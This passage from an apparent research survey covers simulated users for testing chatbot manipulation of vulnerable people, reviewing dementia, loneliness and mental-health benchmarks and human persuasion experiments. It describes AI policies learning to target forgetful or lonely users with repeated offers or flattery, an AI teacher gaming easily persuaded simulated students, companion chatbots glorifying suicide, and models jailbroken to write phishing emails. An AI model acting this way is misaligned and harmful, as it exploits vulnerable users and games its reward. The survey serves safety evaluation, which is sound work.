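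About 77 per cent of the people with dementia never spoke to the caller, compared with 67 per cent of the others. This may have protected some of them. *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults* (Beach, Czaja and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes exposure to scams from vulnerability to them. Missing a call reduces only exposure, and it doesn't protect someone from a chatbot they already talk to every day.

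### The phishing experiment

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested scam emails written by language models on 108 older volunteers, recruited through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to join a study of email behaviour, and each received one to three phishing messages, 268 in total. Anyone who clicked a link saw a page explaining that the message was part of the study.

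Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 18 per cent. Clicking is only the first step in most scams, and the experiment did not test whether anyone would then have handed over money or a password.

Heiding and Lermen point out that the volunteers may have been unusually careful because they knew about the study and received several messages within a few days. Members of a computer club may also be better than their neighbours at spotting a fake email. The rate in ordinary life could therefore be higher.

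The experiment had no younger volunteers and no emails written by people, so it cannot show that either old age or AI made a difference. In an earlier experiment with the same lead author, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), people clicked on 54 per cent of the AI-written emails, the same rate as for emails by human experts, and on 12 per cent of the control emails. Those AI-written emails drew on public information about each recipient, so the older volunteers' lower rate of 11 per cent doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool.

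### Confused speech, intact reasoning

A language model can easily write the hesitant, repetitive messages of someone with a failing memory, but it is harder to make the model reason less well. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, although they studied adults in general rather than people with dementia. They gave questions with a tempting wrong answer to 473 people and several sets of simulated people. One question was how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people say 27, but a hole contains no dirt.

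Each persona prompt stated how much the simulated person tended to question first impressions. In four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every simulated person answered all eight questions correctly, whatever the prompt said. Yet the same simulated people matched their assigned personalities well when they filled in questionnaires about themselves.

Three other models did make the tempting mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern. But between 49 and 85 per cent of their simulated people got full marks on a test, compared with under 10 per cent of real people. Most of the rest got at most one question in four right, and few scored in between.

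Simulators of dementia have had less demanding tests. In *MEMOR-E* (2026), a project on robots that assist people with Alzheimer's disease, a language model played patients at three stages of the disease and answered ten questions as each patient. At the mild stage, its error rate was 5 per cent on memory for events and 10 per cent on reasoning in sequence, although memory for recent events is usually among the first abilities to fail in real patients. With so few questions, the difference between the two error rates could easily be chance, and this part of the project involved no patients.

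Other researchers have asked experts whether a simulated patient seems realistic. *DemMA* (2026), which simulates several types of dementia, scored best on such ratings and on keeping its behaviour stable across a conversation. A patient's life story should stay the same, but her memory may be much better on Tuesday morning than on Wednesday evening. A score for stable behaviour could penalise a simulator that reproduced this change.

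A model told to play a confused person may also say it is confused, which many patients wouldn't do. *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* describes a study in which almost half of the participants with mild Alzheimer's disease overestimated their memory and did not change their minds after learning how they had performed. A safeguard tuned on simulated users who say they are confused could miss these people.

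### Forgetting a refusal

Suppose a woman turns down an insurance policy because her daughter has told her she is already covered. Half an hour later, in the same conversation, the AI assistant offers it again. Using invented numbers, suppose she accepts 2 per cent of the time if she remembers what her daughter said and 30 per cent if she has forgotten. A sale earns the assistant a reward of 1, and repeating the offer reduces the reward by 0.05 through lower ratings.

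| User | Chance of remembering the advice | Chance of accepting | Average reward for repeating the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user who can reread every message | 100% | 2.0% | −0.030 |
| Person with an ordinary memory | 95% | 3.4% | −0.016 |
| Person with a failing memory, good day | 90% | 4.8% | −0.002 |
| Person with a failing memory, bad day | 10% | 27.2% | +0.222 |

This example meets all three conditions for a dangerous omission. Repeating the offer raises the reward on bad days, the policy can recognise a bad day when she asks the same question twice, and the usual simulated user never forgets anything within a conversation. Giving the simulated user a fixed 50 per cent chance of remembering would reveal part of the problem. But repeating the offer would earn the same 0.11 every day, so the developer would not discover that the policy can learn to wait for her bad days.

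A designer can simulate this kind of forgetting by removing earlier messages from the model's input, rather than telling the model to act forgetful. The chance of removal could change from day to day. This extends the earlier idea of limiting a simulated user to a few memory slots. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) instead simulates cognitively impaired patients by steering the model.

However, people can also forget part of a message or misremember it. Yang and colleagues note that cognitive decline makes false memories and distraction more likely. In a 2005 experiment by Ian Skurnik and colleagues, repeatedly telling older adults that a claim was false made them more likely to remember it as true three days later. Later studies of corrections have often failed to find this effect, so designers shouldn't assume that warnings usually backfire. But someone can remember a company's name and forget that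 she heard it in a warning, and deleting the whole message from a simulated user's memory would not reproduce that error.

There is less evidence that older people defer to a confident voice. In the staged scam, about half of those who answered the phone went along with the caller, but their general level of trust didn't predict who would. Memory loss could produce the same behaviour without any special respect for authority, because someone who has forgotten what her bank told her can't use it to check a confident claim. The medium may matter too, since only 8 of the 223 people who were sent the staged scam by email clicked its link. A text-only simulator could therefore underestimate the effect of a phone call or a voice assistant.

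### Deliberate fraud and learned exploitation

Criminals who use language models to write to pensioners, like the syndicates behind romance-baiting, have already chosen whom to exploit, so more realistic simulated users would not stop them. Developers can test whether a model refuses to help by reading its replies, and other people can still intervene after that. For example, a retired physician aged 85, one of the volunteers who clicked in the phishing experiment, had recently avoided losing money in a real scam because the bank declined the transaction.

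Training on sales can teach the insurance assistant to target forgetful customers, even with no criminal involved. The FBI's and FTC's figures would omit most of the resulting sales, because the policy is real and the customer agreed to buy it. Fraud statistics therefore cannot show whether chatbots already do this.

Realistic forgetting matters when a company tests a tool meant to protect people from fraud. Suppose a bank's chatbot warns a customer on Monday about callers who pretend to be officials, and such a call comes on Thursday. If the simulated customer can still read Monday's warning, it will probably refuse the caller, and the bank may conclude that one warning is enough.

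Memory loss also makes complaints a weak safeguard. Yu and colleagues explain that older victims may not realise they were deceived, may forget it, or may be too ashamed to admit it. A company that subtracts complaints from the reward would then penalise a model least for exploiting the customers who forget most. The company could look for exploitation directly by searching real conversations for offers that people first refused and later accepted, and checking whether they had learned anything new in between.

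## Writing vulnerabilities into simulated users

A designer can make a simulated user forget by deleting messages from its input. To make it lonely, ashamed or easy to flatter, the designer has to use a description, a rule or training data. The table lists five methods, roughly in order of effort.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
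| Persona prompt | A description of the person | A language model reads the description before each message | The user's next message | The trait fades or takes over |
| Hidden state | A number, such as loneliness, and a rule for changing it | The simulator updates the number after every reply | A message and a rating that depend on the number | The rule is a guess |
| Training on real messages | Logs of conversations | A model learns to predict what the user writes next | More natural messages | The logs lack the reactions that matter |
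| Reinforcement learning for consistency | Personas and a judge model | Training rewards messages that fit the persona | A steadier character | The character cannot change when it should |
| Control of chosen behaviours | Conversations labelled with a behaviour, such as frustration | A model learns to write messages that fit the label | A user who shows the behaviour on demand | The user shows it whatever the system does |

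### Persona prompts

A persona prompt takes minutes to write, and the model usually sounds right at first. But most models that play users were trained as assistants. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that this training favours cheerful helpfulness, which clashes with playing someone depressed or disagreeable. This may help explain why simulated clients recover too quickly.

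Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured how quickly a trait fades. Four language models played students with moderate or severe ADHD who told a friend about their school day. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Over 28 messages, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

The researchers then tried reminding the model of its role during the conversation. Repeating the whole persona slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 per cent. The best method used a separate model to compare the student's recent symptoms with the earlier ones and write a specific correction. It slowed the decline by 87 per cent, but the average still fell from 26.6 to 18.9.

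That last result may overstate how well the method works, because the corrections were based on the same ratings that the researchers used to measure success. The study also had no human comparison, and a real student with ADHD might show fewer symptoms too once the conversation moved on from lessons and homework. Still, a drop of almost three-quarters is a serious problem for a long test. If a simulated user is no longer vulnerable by the twentieth message, the test will miss any manipulation that starts then.

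Simulators can also reduce a trait to a caricature. In *HumanLLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise simulators that turn "extroverted" into "talkative" in every situation, even though a talkative person may fall silent if she feels watched. They had a language model summarise about 50 papers on each of 244 traits and psychological effects. Language models also wrote training conversations and 11,359 scenarios, each combining two to five of the traits and effects.

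A small model scored 54.4 per cent on a checklist of how the traits should interact, and 70.3 per cent after training on these conversations. The scale runs from −100 to 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.1 per cent without this training. These scores measure agreement with summaries of the literature, because language models wrote both the conversations and the checklists. A simulator built this way will act out a textbook effect whether or not it is real. Wang and colleagues kept only effects with enough empirical support, but ego depletion would probably have passed that check before large replications failed to reproduce it.

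### A lonely user with a hidden state

With a hidden state, the designer decides how a weakness rises, falls and affects the user's reactions. Suppose L is how much a simulated user wants company right now, from 0 to 1. She starts each evening at 0.8. After each of the chatbot's replies, a second model labels the reply as warm (w = 1) or not (w = 0), and the simulator updates L. All the numbers here are invented:

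L → L + 0.2(0.8 − L) − 0.08w

Warm replies relieve her loneliness, while the middle term pulls L back towards 0.8. The simulator uses the new value of L to prompt the language model for her next message and to calculate her rating. When L is above 0.6, she mentions her quiet flat and puts off saying goodbye. Below that, her messages are shorter and she talks about her plans. She always rates an honest reply 0.7, but she rates a flattering one 0.5 + 0.4L.

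| Point in the evening | L | Rating for flattery | Rating for honesty | Gain from flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.70 | +0.12 |
| After 5 warm replies | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.70 | +0.01 |
| After 10 warm replies | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.70 | −0.02 |

A contented user with an L of 0.2 would rate flattery 0.58, so flattering her would lower the reward by 0.12. A policy trained on both users could therefore learn to flatter only users who mention a quiet flat. Because a formula sets the rating, the language model's politeness cannot affect the reward.

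The policy can also learn something from the formula that the designer never intended. If the reward covers the whole evening, the best policy under this rule is to flatter her without warmth. L then stays at 0.8, and every reply earns 0.82. Some real chatbots might profit by keeping people lonely in this way, or real people might soon tire of cold flattery. The simulator cannot show whether either would happen, because its result follows from the designer's guess about how warmth and flattery work.

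The language model's messages may also fail to reflect L. If it writes a cheerful message when L is 0.8, the policy has no cue that the user is vulnerable and may look more honest than it would with a real person. This simulated user also doesn't form attachments. Modeling attachment would require a second variable that carries over from one evening to the next.

### Training on real messages

User models trained on real users' messages avoid some of the habits of assistants. Naous and colleagues found that assistants performed worse with their trained user model than with prompted ones, and they attribute this to its greater realism. Realism may be only part of the reason, since trained user models also had trouble following their task instructions in the later comparison with human customers.

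For vulnerabilities, the larger problem is gaps in the logs, which seldom record who was lonely or short of sleep. If the chatbot in the logs never pleaded with anyone to stay, they also lack examples of how lonely people respond to pleading, and a model trained on them has to extrapolate. Volunteers could fill in a loneliness questionnaire and share their conversations, which would identify lonely users but not supply the missing examples.

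*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) evaluates simulators by training an assistant with each one and asking people which assistant they prefer. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but people also tend to prefer flattery, so a simulator could score well by producing a more sycophantic assistant.

### Rewarding consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to stop simulated users from drifting by training them with reinforcement learning. Their main reward is the share of a user's messages that fit the persona:

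C = [J(P, r₁) + J(P, r₂) + … + J(P, r_T)] / T

Here P is the persona prompt, r₁ to r_T are the user's T messages, and J is 1 if a judge model finds the message consistent with the prompt and 0 otherwise. The researchers also measured whether messages contradicted each other and whether the answers to questions about the person stayed the same throughout. Training on the main reward raised C by 37.6 per cent for simulated patients, 20.6 per cent for students and 58.5 per cent for partners in casual conversation.

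Making simulated users consistent can prevent an AI from earning reward without getting better at its task. In earlier research that Abdulhai and colleagues describe, an AI teacher learned to persuade simulated students to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach. The teacher earned reward without teaching better because the students were much too easy to persuade.

The same training can remove the reactions needed to test for manipulation. If the prompt describes a user as lonely and she writes that she feels better after an hour of warm conversation, the judge may mark that message as inconsistent. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. To avoid this, the judge could compare each message with the user's current state instead of the original prompt. In the example above, a message about feeling better would then be consistent when L is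 0.44 and inconsistent when it is 0.80.

### Controlling a chosen behaviour

Designers sometimes want a simulated user to show a particular behaviour on demand, such as frustration. In a common method, an automatic annotator reads each logged conversation in full and labels the user, and a model then learns to write messages that fit the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this builds the old assistant's behaviour into the simulated user. If people in the logs were frustrated because the old assistant was unhelpful, the simulated user will be frustrated even with a perfect assistant.

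In their numerical example, a recommender showed two items equally often. Users bought one item 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, so half of the conversations ended in a purchase. A new recommender that always shows the better-selling item would sell it to 80 per cent of real users. But the simulator still predicts 50 per cent, because it in effect fixes who will buy, at the old rate, before the recommendation is made.

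This error could hide manipulation. If the old chatbot never pressured anyone, the logs will contain few people labelled as giving in to pressure. The simulator will then produce just as few when a new chatbot does apply pressure.

The error also compounds over a conversation. Tennenholtz and colleagues divide the probability of the user's messages among real people by their probability in the simulator. They prove that the variance of this ratio is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1, where T is the number of turns and η is the least variance that any one turn contributes. If η is 0.1, the minimum variance is 0.6 after 5 turns and 5.7 after 20.

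They propose three remedies. A designer can limit the labels to ones fixed before the conversation, such as age. The simulator can instead update the label every turn from the conversation so far, as it does with L. Or the designer can train the simulator with information about the system it will face, such as that system's instructions. This last remedy is awkward for testing manipulation, because a simulated user who has read the chatbot's instructions to sell something may expect the sales pitch.

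### Three tests with simulated patients

Three projects have used persona prompts to test how chatbots respond to people with mental health problems. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIRROR-Eval, and *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) described a test for suicide risk.

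| | SIM-VAIL | MIRROR-Eval | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 5 psychiatric vulnerabilities, each with 6 intents | 6 people aged 13 to 68, each at 2 stages of a suicidal crisis | 10 people, with youth excluded |
| Systems tested | 9 chatbot models | 6 products in 8 configurations | 3 models in early trials |
| Conversations | 810, of up to 10 turns | 960, of 20 turns | 5 per persona |
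| Model playing the user | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 3 27B | Claude Opus, GPT-5 or GPT-4 |
| Main judge | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus |

SIM-VAIL simulates users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. The users' six intents include getting a belief confirmed, becoming dependent on the chatbot and getting permission for something risky. The judge scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the most concerning. Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They generally rose as conversations went on. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same intents got safer replies.

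Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies scored 0.41 points lower on average, so one bad reply can make later ones worse.

Twenty-seven doctors rated the realism of the simulated users' messages 4.15 out of 5 on average. The researchers stress that these users are not calibrated copies of real patients, and that the tests bypassed the apps people actually use. They call their results a "risk floor", which may be too strong because the model playing the user was instructed to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure. Ordinary conversations with similar people could well go better.

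MIRROR-Eval tested products through their public interfaces, and its judge counted harmful behaviours such as glorifying suicide or discouraging contact with other people. At least five occurred in 77 to 93 per cent of conversations with Replika and three Character.AI characters. The figure was 82.5 per cent for Grok 4.3, 35.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 10.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Recognising the risk was not enough to prevent these behaviours, since Grok fully recognised it in 85 per cent of its conversations.

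The choice of persona made a large difference. When the user was planning suicide, the companion apps averaged 29.2 harmful behaviours per conversation with a 68-year-old widow and 8.9 with a 26-year-old woman. With only one persona of each kind, we cannot tell whether age, bereavement or some other detail caused the gap. Liao and colleagues also warn that the single judge model may be biased and may react more strongly when a user describes a plan. All six personas reflect life in Singapore, so the results may differ elsewhere. Six experts reviewed the judge's definitions, but their review did not check whether the judge applied them correctly.

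The VERA-MH results are early and much less certain. GPT-5 received the most "best practice" ratings of the three models, but a different model simulated the user for each chatbot, so the comparison isn't fair. Clinicians rated the simulated users 4.1 out of 5 for realism, after an earlier version was too direct and forthcoming. The judge was more lenient than the clinicians and matched their ratings only 41 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves. Belli and colleagues left young people out because testing safety for them raises many more questions.

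### What happens to the simulated person

These three tests measure how a chatbot behaves towards a person played by a language model. They don't measure how the conversation would change a real person with the same vulnerability. SIM-VAIL is named after "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", but its judge scores the chatbot's behaviour. If a simulated user with psychosis becomes more convinced of a delusion, it may be because the prompt told the model playing the user to push the conversation that way.

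Like SAFE-Teen, these tests can detect when a trained chatbot mistreats people who write like the simulated users. They cannot predict what a chatbot would learn from such people's ratings, or show whether a reply that the judge labels harmless would slowly make a real person more dependent.

Using one model in several roles adds another source of error. In one early VERA-MH trial, Claude Opus played the user, the chatbot and the judge. If a model mistakes a certain kind of reassurance for good support, it may offer that reassurance as the chatbot, accept it gratefully as the user and approve of it as the judge.

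Weilnhammer and colleagues checked for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score in SIM-VAIL, 1.02, when Claude models played the user and the judge. When GPT-5 played both roles, Sonnet 4.5's score was 1.90. That is still better than the second-best chatbot's 3.02, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because the 3.02 came from the test run with Claude models. In a separate check, four judge models scored their own replies as less concerning than other judges did.

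Developers can reduce this bias by swapping models between roles, but the number of combinations to test rises quickly. Three models already give nine pairings of user and judge. Swapping also cannot remove faults that the models share, such as the cheerfulness that comes from training as an assistant.

### A tool for exploitation

A simulator that reacted to manipulation exactly as a lonely person does would also be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate lonely people. A romance-baiting syndicate could rehearse thousands of approaches on it overnight. A company could train a policy on months of simulated attachment in a few days, with no real customers to complain.

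The personas in the three tests pose little of this risk. They write like vulnerable people, but their reactions come from a prompt, so an exploiter would learn little from them about what works on real people. An exploiter would gain more from knowing how much a given tactic changes a lonely person's behaviour. A realistic test requires the same information, so the danger will grow as simulators improve.

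One answer is that exploiters don't need simulators. Criminals can practise on real victims, companies can run A/B tests on millions of users, and training on user feedback can find a weakness nobody has modelled. Safety researchers cannot ethically experiment on people in crisis, so they may gain more from a good simulator than exploiters would. This is a strong argument for building a simulator but a weaker one for publishing it, because a published simulator would let exploiters test manipulation faster and without victims who might complain.

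Restricting access is another answer. Liao and colleagues limit their dataset to verified researchers and describe harmful behaviours without supplying prompts that provoke them. Weilnhammer and colleagues released their software and data so that others can test chatbots and build safeguards. Open release seems reasonable for personas whose reactions are invented. For a simulator based on measured human reactions, an independent organisation could keep the simulator private, test chatbots that companies submit and report only one overall score per test. A company could not easily train on that score, although it could still learn something by submitting many versions of its chatbot.

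Developers could also use an accurate simulator to train manipulation out of a chatbot, by subtracting any reward a reply earns only with vulnerable users. Adding that amount instead would train the chatbot to exploit them, so protecting users requires controlling who can use the simulator and for what.

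## Testing whether simulated vulnerabilities match human ones

The doctors who reviewed SIM-VAIL's simulated patients rated them highly for realism, but they judged only what the patients wrote. A simulated user can write like a lonely person and still respond to flattery like someone who isn't lonely. Developers can compare simulated users with people at four levels.

| Level | Question | Method |
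|---|---|---|
| Messages | Do the simulated user's messages read as a person's? | A judge tries to tell real conversations from simulated ones |
| Ratings | Do simulated users and people rate the same systems alike? | Correlate the two sets of ratings |
| Reaction to change | When the system behaves differently, do simulated users change as people do? | Give both groups two versions of the system |
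| Moderation effect | Does a vulnerability strengthen that reaction as much as it does in people? | Give both groups two versions, and compare users with and without the vulnerability |

### Messages and ratings

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers solved maths problems or wrote documents with the help of nine AI assistants. GPT-4o then played the users on the same tasks and rated the assistants. With a basic prompt, its messages about maths averaged 88 words, compared with 15.5 for people's.

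The simulated messages became more realistic when the prompt included a detailed profile of the user, including how thoroughly they answered questions. When the researchers averaged ratings by assistant and type of task, the best profiles also raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. But GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the same person's real conversation, which a developer testing a new product would not have.

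Describing only a user's writing style did little to improve agreement on ratings. Realistic spelling mistakes are therefore weak evidence that a simulated user will judge a chatbot as a person would.

The averages also leave out differences between people. When two people discussed the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed 78.5 per cent of the time. A vulnerability is a difference between people, so a simulator can match average ratings without reproducing it. The index by Zhou and colleagues, which also compares messages and ratings, has the same limitation.

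### Reactions to a changed system

Developers often need to know how people will react to a system that nobody has used yet. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes in 4,146 conversations. The researchers randomly sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a bad assistant, which misread keywords and searched the catalogue poorly. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at every turn. They reported more than twice as much frustration with the bad assistant as with the good one (0.16 against 0.06).

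The researchers then trained a simulator only on conversations with the good assistant and had it talk to the bad one, a test they call counterfactual validation. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a summary also called *ConvApparel*, describe the results for three simulators. The first relied on a prompt and mostly stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The second received examples of similar human conversations before each message, and the third was trained on people's messages. These two expressed more frustration and rejected more recommendations, although they had no examples of conversations with the bad assistant.

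Yet a classifier trained to spot simulated conversations recognised nearly all of them, including those from the best simulator. A simulated user can therefore react in the same direction as a human even if its messages don't pass as human. For a manipulation test, that is better than a simulated user that uses slang perfectly but never loses patience.

The size of these reactions is less certain than their direction. The researchers used a language model to judge frustration, and it exaggerated the difference between the two assistants compared with participants' own reports. The bad assistant was also incompetent rather than manipulative. Incompetence annoys people, whereas a flattering assistant may please them. To test for manipulation, a developer could use the same design with an honest chatbot in training and a manipulative one in the test.

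Simulated users can give realistic answers yet react too strongly or too weakly to attempts to influence them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used data from an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, which tested 11 ways of changing attitudes and behaviour on climate change. Three small, older language models answered as each participant. On a scale from 0 to 100, their answers were off by about 25 points on average, hardly more than the predictions of two standard regression methods. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates.

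Choosing the prompt that produces the most realistic answers could make this worse. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar people, errors in the answers fell to their lowest level, but errors in the effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

The models also linked belief to action too closely. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with what they did about it, compared with 0.39 among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini. A simulator with this fault could overstate how often people who believe a chatbot's claim will act on it.

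### Matching the average and missing the vulnerability

A simulator can match people's average reaction and still leave out a vulnerability. Suppose researchers measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how willing people are to follow bad advice after an honest or a manipulative conversation. The table uses invented numbers to show how many points manipulation adds.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
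| Lonely | 12 | 9 |
| Not lonely | 5 | 8 |
| Average, with equal groups | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Moderation effect (lonely minus not lonely) | 7 | 1 |

The average reaction matches, but the difference between lonely users and everyone else has shrunk from 7 points in humans to 1 in simulation. Suppose each added point earns a policy one unit of reward, and manipulation reduces its reward by 10 units through lower ratings. With real people, manipulating a lonely user gains 2 units and manipulating anyone else loses 5, so training favours a policy that targets lonely people. With simulated users, manipulation loses 1 unit on lonely users and 2 on the rest, so the policy learns to be honest with everyone. To the developer, the simulator would appear well validated and the policy harmless.

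Measuring a moderation effect takes many more people than measuring an average effect. Suppose N people take part, half of them get the manipulative version, and individual scores have a variance of σ² in every group. The average effect is the difference between two groups of N/2 people, so its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

The moderation effect compares four groups of N/4 people: lonely or not, and manipulated or not. Its variance is

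4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

The estimate of a moderation effect has four times the variance of the estimate of an average effect, and both variances are inversely proportional to the sample size. Detecting a moderation effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

The next table assumes a standard deviation of 22 points, about the spread of belief changes in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), an experiment covered below.

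| Goal | People needed for an 80 per cent chance of success |
|---|---|
| Detect the average effect of 8.5 points | 210 |
| Detect an average effect of 7 points | 310 |
| Detect a moderation effect of 7 points | 1,240 |
| Show that the human effect of 7 differs from the simulator's 1 | 1,690 |

The last row assumes the developer runs the simulator enough times to make its random error negligible. All four rows assume equal groups. If only 10 per cent of a random sample were lonely, detecting the 7-point moderation effect would take about 3,450 people instead of 1,240, so screening for loneliness first and recruiting equal numbers is cheaper.

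### The right reaction for the wrong reason

A simulated user may react as people do to one tactic but not to another. For example, a lonely person who keeps chatting for company may leave once the chatbot turns cold, while a simulated user that keeps chatting to be polite stays.

In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) checked whether a model can reproduce people's reasons. They asked 94 women in India to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens, and to explain why. Language models sorted the written answers into reasons for and against, such as price or trust in the product's claims. Adding these reasons to a statistical model reduced its average error in predicting the women's ratings from 0.86 to 0.63.

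The researchers then had a language model guess each woman's reasons from her background, her sunscreen habits and the product description. They put the guesses into the same statistical model for 30 difficult cases.

| Reasons supplied | Average error |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Another woman's or another product's, chosen at random | 1.85 |
| The language model's guesses | 2.28 |

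The guesses were worse than having none because the language model tended to repeat the product's selling points. If a woman doubted that plant ingredients would protect her skin, the model might list those ingredients as a reason to buy. A simulated user that did this would look easy to persuade, but a developer would learn little from it about which arguments persuade people.

The study was small, covered one type of product, and came from two researchers at the same company. The women explained their ratings only after giving them, so some of their reasons may be later justifications. But the result still gives reason not to accept a simulated user's plausible explanation as evidence that it reacts as people do.

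### Human experiments to compare with

A developer needs human results to test a simulator against. The largest set comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, in which Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people. Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence their views on public policies, investments or food supplements. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In another, they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

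In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, perhaps because they put people off or because the model used them more on people who were already resisting.

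Shen and colleagues also found that manipulative language poorly predicts how much people's beliefs change. They applied existing manipulation detectors to 1,035 conversations and compared the results with how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak, at 0.14. A judge that counts manipulative replies can detect a chatbot's attempts to manipulate, which are a good reason to fix it, but cannot replace data on how people respond.

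Simulated users can also distort the count of manipulative tactics. When the DeepMind researchers generated artificial conversations, the model used these tactics more often than it did with real people.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial, but one that measured more traits that might make someone vulnerable. Its 233 participants discussed invented shopping decisions or emotional problems with a neutral chatbot, a manipulative one, or a manipulative one that also had a list of psychological tactics. When discussing emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8 per cent of cases with the neutral chatbot and 42.3 per cent with the manipulative one. Adding the list of tactics made no further difference (41.5 per cent).

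Before the experiment, participants answered questionnaires on self-esteem, social support, personality and other traits. In the shopping decisions, people with lower self-esteem tended to make worse changes (p = 0.03). The analysis estimated a single effect of self-esteem across all three chatbots, so it did not test whether self-esteem moderated the effect of manipulation. If people with low self-esteem also made worse changes with the neutral chatbot, manipulation could have moved people with low and high self-esteem equally. The researchers tested many traits, so one such result could easily be chance. The trial was also too small to measure moderation well, since splitting each of its six groups by self-esteem would leave about 19 people in each half.

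In Shen and colleagues' experiment, people chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, a benign one or none. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

Four language models then predicted each person's final belief from the conversation and their starting belief. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, but the best model's typical error was still about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone. Adding the person's demographics and personality hardly helped. Perhaps those traits don't matter much, or the conversation already reveals what is relevant, or the models can't use the information effectively. Only an analysis of the people themselves could separate these explanations.

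| Study | Traits measured that could matter for vulnerability | Groups and situations missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | AI literacy and trust in AI, both measured after the conversation | No focus on vulnerable people; no companionship, romance or mental health |
| Sabour and colleagues | Self-esteem, social support, personality, susceptibility to online deception, attitude to AI | Under-18s and people with a reported physical or mental illness |
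| Shen and colleagues | Personality, values, AI literacy and trust in AI | Adults recruited online only; no high-stakes problems |

None of the three main analyses estimates how much more strongly manipulation affected people with a given vulnerability than people without it. The data from Shen and colleagues come closest to allowing this. If their six groups were of equal size, about 690 people talked to a chatbot that had either a harmful goal or no goal. Splitting these people in half by a trait would give about a 55 per cent chance of detecting a 7-point difference between the halves in the effect of the harmful goal.

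The DeepMind data include enough people, but the comparison group is less suitable because it read cards instead of talking to an honest chatbot. The results therefore mix the effects of manipulation and of having a conversation. A conversation can also change how much someone trusts AI, which makes trust measured afterwards a poor way to group people. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a simulator that matches Americans may not match Indians.

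All three studies can still help test whether simulated users match people's average reactions. A developer could run simulated users through the same conversations and compare how far their beliefs move with how far the human participants' beliefs moved. Keeping some human results unpublished until after such a test would help, since language models can memorise famous experiments.

### Ethical limits and substitutes

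The gaps in these data are mostly deliberate. The DeepMind researchers consider causing real harm in an experiment indefensible, so they used fictional investments and supplements. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with illnesses to protect them from distress, and Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm. All three teams told participants afterwards what the chatbot had been doing.

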